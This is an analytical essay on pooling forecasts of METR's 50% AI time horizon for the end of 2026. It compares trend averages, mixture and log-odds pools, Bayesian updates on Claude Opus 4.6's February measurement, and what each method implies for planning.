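In January 2026, a forecaster could ask what the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model would be at the end of the year. This question is useful for comparing pooling methods because METR's data supported two quite different trends and Cotra published a forecast. The pooled figures below are original calculations for illustration, not forecasts by METR or Cotra.

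Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late November 2025, 13 months before the deadline. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 5 × 2^(13/7), or 18 hours. Doubling every four months, which is between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and models since 2024, would give 48 hours.

On January 14, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The median was a small upward adjustment to the long-run trend. On a logarithmic scale, it was less than a third of the way from the slow trend's projection to the fast trend's.

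### Averaging the two trends

Giving the trends equal weight does not settle the forecast, because there are several things to average.

| What the forecaster averages | Result |
|---|---|
| Doubling times (7 and 4 months) | 26 hours |
| Logarithms of the horizons (geometric mean) | 29 hours |
| The horizons themselves (arithmetic mean) | 33 hours |

The geometric mean seems the most natural choice, since horizons grow by multiplication. It is 1.6 times the slow trend's forecast, and the fast trend's forecast is 1.6 times the geometric mean. Averaging the number of doublings each trend predicts gives the same result. But the choice hardly matters here, because going from 26 hours to 33 takes less than two months at the average pace.

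The choice of pool matters more for the probability of a long horizon. Suppose each trend's forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale). The horizon then has about a two-thirds chance of being between 12 and 27 hours if the slow trend holds, and between 32 and 71 hours if the fast trend holds. The table compares the scenario mixture with a single curve centered on 29 hours that has the same factor of 1.5. The mixture averages the two trends' probabilities, using a 50% chance (π) that the fast trend holds.

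| Forecast | Below 15 hours | Above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow trend | 32% | 3% |
| Fast trend | 0.2% | 67% |
| Single curve centered on 29 hours | 5% | 22% |
| Mixture, π = 50% | 16% | 35% |

The single curve and the mixture have the same median, but the mixture gives much more probability to both extremes. Averaging the forecasts first removes the disagreement between the trends, leaving only the error that each trend would have if it were right. The mixture keeps both sources of uncertainty. Widening the single curve to a factor of 1.9, which matches the mixture's overall spread, raises its chance of exceeding 40 hours to 31% and closes most of the gap to the mixture. The rest of the gap comes from the mixture's shape, which is nearly flat between 18 and 48 hours on a logarithmic scale instead of peaking at 29 hours.

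The mixture is a linear pool. The single curve comes from averaging the logarithms of the two trends' probability curves, which is the equivalent of a log-odds pool for whole distributions. Applying the log-odds pool to the 3% and 67% gives a similar answer, 19%. The single curve makes sense if both trends are imperfect estimates of one underlying pace, so that the truth probably lies between them. If either the old pace or the new one will hold, the mixture is the better description, because 29 hours is a compromise between two forecasts, one of which is nearly right. In January, researchers were arguing over whether a break had occurred, which seems closer to the second case.

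Extremizing the mixture would be hard to justify, because the correction is for forecasters who each hold different evidence, and both trends come from the same METR measurements. With a = 1.5, it would lower the 35% to 28%.

These percentages are for the true horizon, while Cotra forecast the figure that METR would report. If METR's measurement is typically off by a further factor of two, the chance of a reported horizon above 40 hours is 37% with the mixture and 35% with the single curve. The noise would then hide most of the difference between the two methods, but that difference still matters to anyone preparing for what AI can really do.

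Cotra's forecast leaned toward the slow trend, roughly matching a mixture that gives the faster trend a one-in-three chance. The median of 24 hours corresponds to a π of about 36%, and the 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours corresponds to a π of about 27%.

### Adding track records and a crowd

Performance weights require a track record for each trend, and in January a forecaster could have built only a makeshift one. In the original version of METR's estimates, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. From that starting point, the slow trend would have predicted a horizon of 137 minutes nine months later, and the fast trend 266. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289. If each trend were weighted by the inverse of its squared logarithmic error, the fast trend would get 99% of the weight, and the combined forecast for the end of 2026 would be 47 hours.

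This is a single resolved question, though, and analysts had identified the fast trend partly from the same 2025 models. Nobody had to commit to it in February 2025. Moving halfway back to equal weights would give the fast trend 74% of the weight and produce a forecast of 37 hours. Proper performance weights would need several forecasts recorded before the results came out, preferably including some from a period when progress slowed. With one question a year, even five results would take until 2030.

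The closest crowd forecasts are LEAP's spring 2026 medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours, but these are for the 80% horizon. When that survey opened, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about eight times the record 80% horizon. Multiplying LEAP's forecasts by eight gives 50% horizons of 27 and 28 hours, close to the geometric mean. The conversion is rough because the two horizons seemed to have stopped rising at the same rate. The panelists also had three or four more months of data than Cotra did, so comparing their accuracy directly would be unfair.

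To defer to a market, a forecaster would need contracts with several thresholds, such as 20, 40 and 80 hours, because one price gives only one point on the curve. The contracts would also have to specify what happens if METR can't produce a usable figure. Suppose traders see a 35% chance of a horizon above 40 hours, but also a 20% chance that METR will publish nothing suitable and the contract will resolve as "no". If the two are independent, a contract that pays $1 should trade at 28 cents. Reading that price as a 28% chance of a horizon above 40 hours would understate the traders' 35% estimate, because the price also reflects their doubt that METR will publish a suitable figure.

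### What the February measurement changed

On February 20, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which led Cotra to revise the forecast on March 5, seven weeks after making it. The new model had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and one more doubling would now be enough to reach 24 hours, with more than ten months left in the year. Starting from 12 hours, even the slow trend would give 34 hours by the end of the year, and the fast one 74.

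Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a compiler and ported a large game, projects that could take one person weeks or months. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours, which would require the horizon to double about every three and a half months from the February figure.

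The measurement alone is much weaker evidence about which trend was right. By early February, the slow trend implied a horizon of 6.4 hours and the fast one 7.7. METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a typical error of about a factor of two. With an error that large, a result of 12 hours is only 1.23 times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one, so π rises from 50% to 55%. The chance that the horizon will exceed 40 hours by the end of the year rises from 35% to 38%.

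Even this small change came mostly from how high the measurement was. If METR had reported 7.7 hours, exactly what the fast trend predicted, π would have risen only to 51%, because the trends had not yet had time to diverge much.

Eleven independent measurements, each with a ratio of 1.23, would raise π from 50% to 90%. Later measurements count for more because the gap between the trends keeps growing. The table starts with the real February figure, then adds three hypothetical models that land exactly on the fast trend.

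| Date in 2026 | Slow trend | Fast trend | Measured | π afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 6.4 hours | 7.7 hours | 12 hours | 55% |
| Late May | 9 hours | 14 hours | 14 hours | 60% |
| Late August | 12 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 71% |
| Late November | 16 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours | 85% |

The forecaster would still be only 85% sure with a month to go. These figures also assume that the measurement errors are independent, but the models attempt the same tasks and so may share errors. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%. If it raised the five-hour starting point by a similar percentage, the comparison between the trends would hardly change. An error confined to the longest tasks is more damaging, because it affects only the newer models and can look like a change in the trend.

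Later measurements were also less useful because METR's tasks were becoming too easy. On May 8, METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The fast trend would pass 16 hours in June, just as the two trends were becoming easy to tell apart, so METR would have needed new tasks to produce the last two measurements in the table.

### A third trend

The February figure was above both trends. Growth from five hours to 12 in two and a half months is a doubling every two months, much faster than in either scenario. Bayes' rule can't reveal this problem because it only divides probability between the scenarios the forecaster has listed. If both fit the data poorly, the one that fits slightly better still gains probability.

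With measurement error of a factor of two, a result of at least 12 hours had an 18% chance under the slow trend and a 26% chance under the fast one, so it was a fairly weak hint that the list was incomplete. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed another reason for caution: the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was roughly on the straight line through two earlier models, o3 and GPT-5.2. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations on March 3, less than two weeks after adding the model.

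*METR Time Horizons* had already estimated a doubling time of about three months for models released in 2025 alone. This possible third trend would give 101 hours by the end of 2026. Suppose a forecaster had given it a 20% probability in January and divided the rest equally between the other two trends. The chance of exceeding 40 hours would have been 47%, compared with 35% without the third trend. The February measurement would then have raised it to 52%. Adding the third trend would have changed the forecast by 12 percentage points, more than twice the change from the February measurement.

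Cotra gave another reason to keep some probability on very long horizons. A project of several months is usually much easier to divide into smaller pieces than a task of an hour or a day. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and manage the division of work themselves, they may be able to keep making progress on projects of any length. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because the people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. But neither of the original trends accounts for the possibility.

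### Comparing with the latest results

At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, the original five hours would grow to 61 hours by the end of 2026, between the four-month and three-month trends. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) provides a more direct figure, citing The Information's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it almost exactly matches what the fast trend would give for late November.

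But METR's tasks have changed since January. According to Newsroom America, the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal notes that the human completion times are mostly estimates. The January revision changed GPT-5's result by 55%. If the new tasks changed the result by as much in either direction, 40 hours on the new set could correspond to between 26 and 62 hours on the old one. That range includes the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the fast trend.

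The year also isn't over, and a model released late in December probably won't have a published result by the deadline, because METR says that testing a model usually takes at least one or two weeks. That delay would lower the reported record without changing what AI can do.

If 40 hours turns out to be right, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, but 40 hours was at the 80th percentile of that forecast, so the forecast was hardly a failure. The March guess of over 100 hours would be too high by a factor of at least 2.5. Cotra may have been right to raise the January forecast but raised it too much.

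A single outcome isn't enough to rank the pooling methods, even if everyone agrees on its value. A common way to score a probability curve is to take the logarithm of its height at the outcome. By this measure, the single curve centered on 29 hours scores higher than the mixture if the outcome is between about 19 and 46 hours, and lower outside that range. The single curve would score higher at 40 hours, even though the mixture gave a higher probability to exceeding 40. A modest change in METR's tasks could reverse the ranking, for example by moving the measured outcome from 40 to 50 hours.

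### What each method would have told a planner

METR itself could use such a forecast, because it needed new tasks before the old ones became too easy for models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind its original calculations mostly took people eight hours or less. If horizons were heading for 18 hours, METR could have managed for the year with tasks lasting up to a few days. If they were heading for 48 hours, it needed many tasks lasting a week or more, which take much longer to write and test.

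Suppose the extra cost of preparing for horizons above 40 hours is a quarter of the loss from being unprepared for them. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a horizon above 40 hours is more than 25%.

| Method | Median forecast | Chance above 40 hours | Prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trend | 18 hours | 3% | No |
| Cotra in January | 24 hours | 20% | No |
| Single curve, equal weights | 29 hours | 22% | No |
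| Mixture, π = 50% | 29 hours | 35% | Yes |
| Mixture after February | 32 hours | 38% | Yes |
| Halfway performance weights | 37 hours | 43% | Yes |
| Three-trend mixture after February | 42 hours | 52% | Yes |
| Fast trend | 48 hours | 67% | Yes |

The third and fourth rows have the same median but lead to opposite decisions. A planner who asked only for the most likely length would have had no reason to choose between them. The February measurement didn't change the decision supported by the mixture, and someone who started with π at 50% could have begun writing the longer tasks in January.

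Whether to prepare also depends on the costs. If preparing cost half as much as being unprepared, only the fast trend and the three-trend mixture would have justified preparing. METR could also have written a few week-long tasks right away and decided later whether to write the rest. But in the imagined series of measurements, π was still only 60% in late May, so waiting for clear evidence would have used up much of the time needed to write them.
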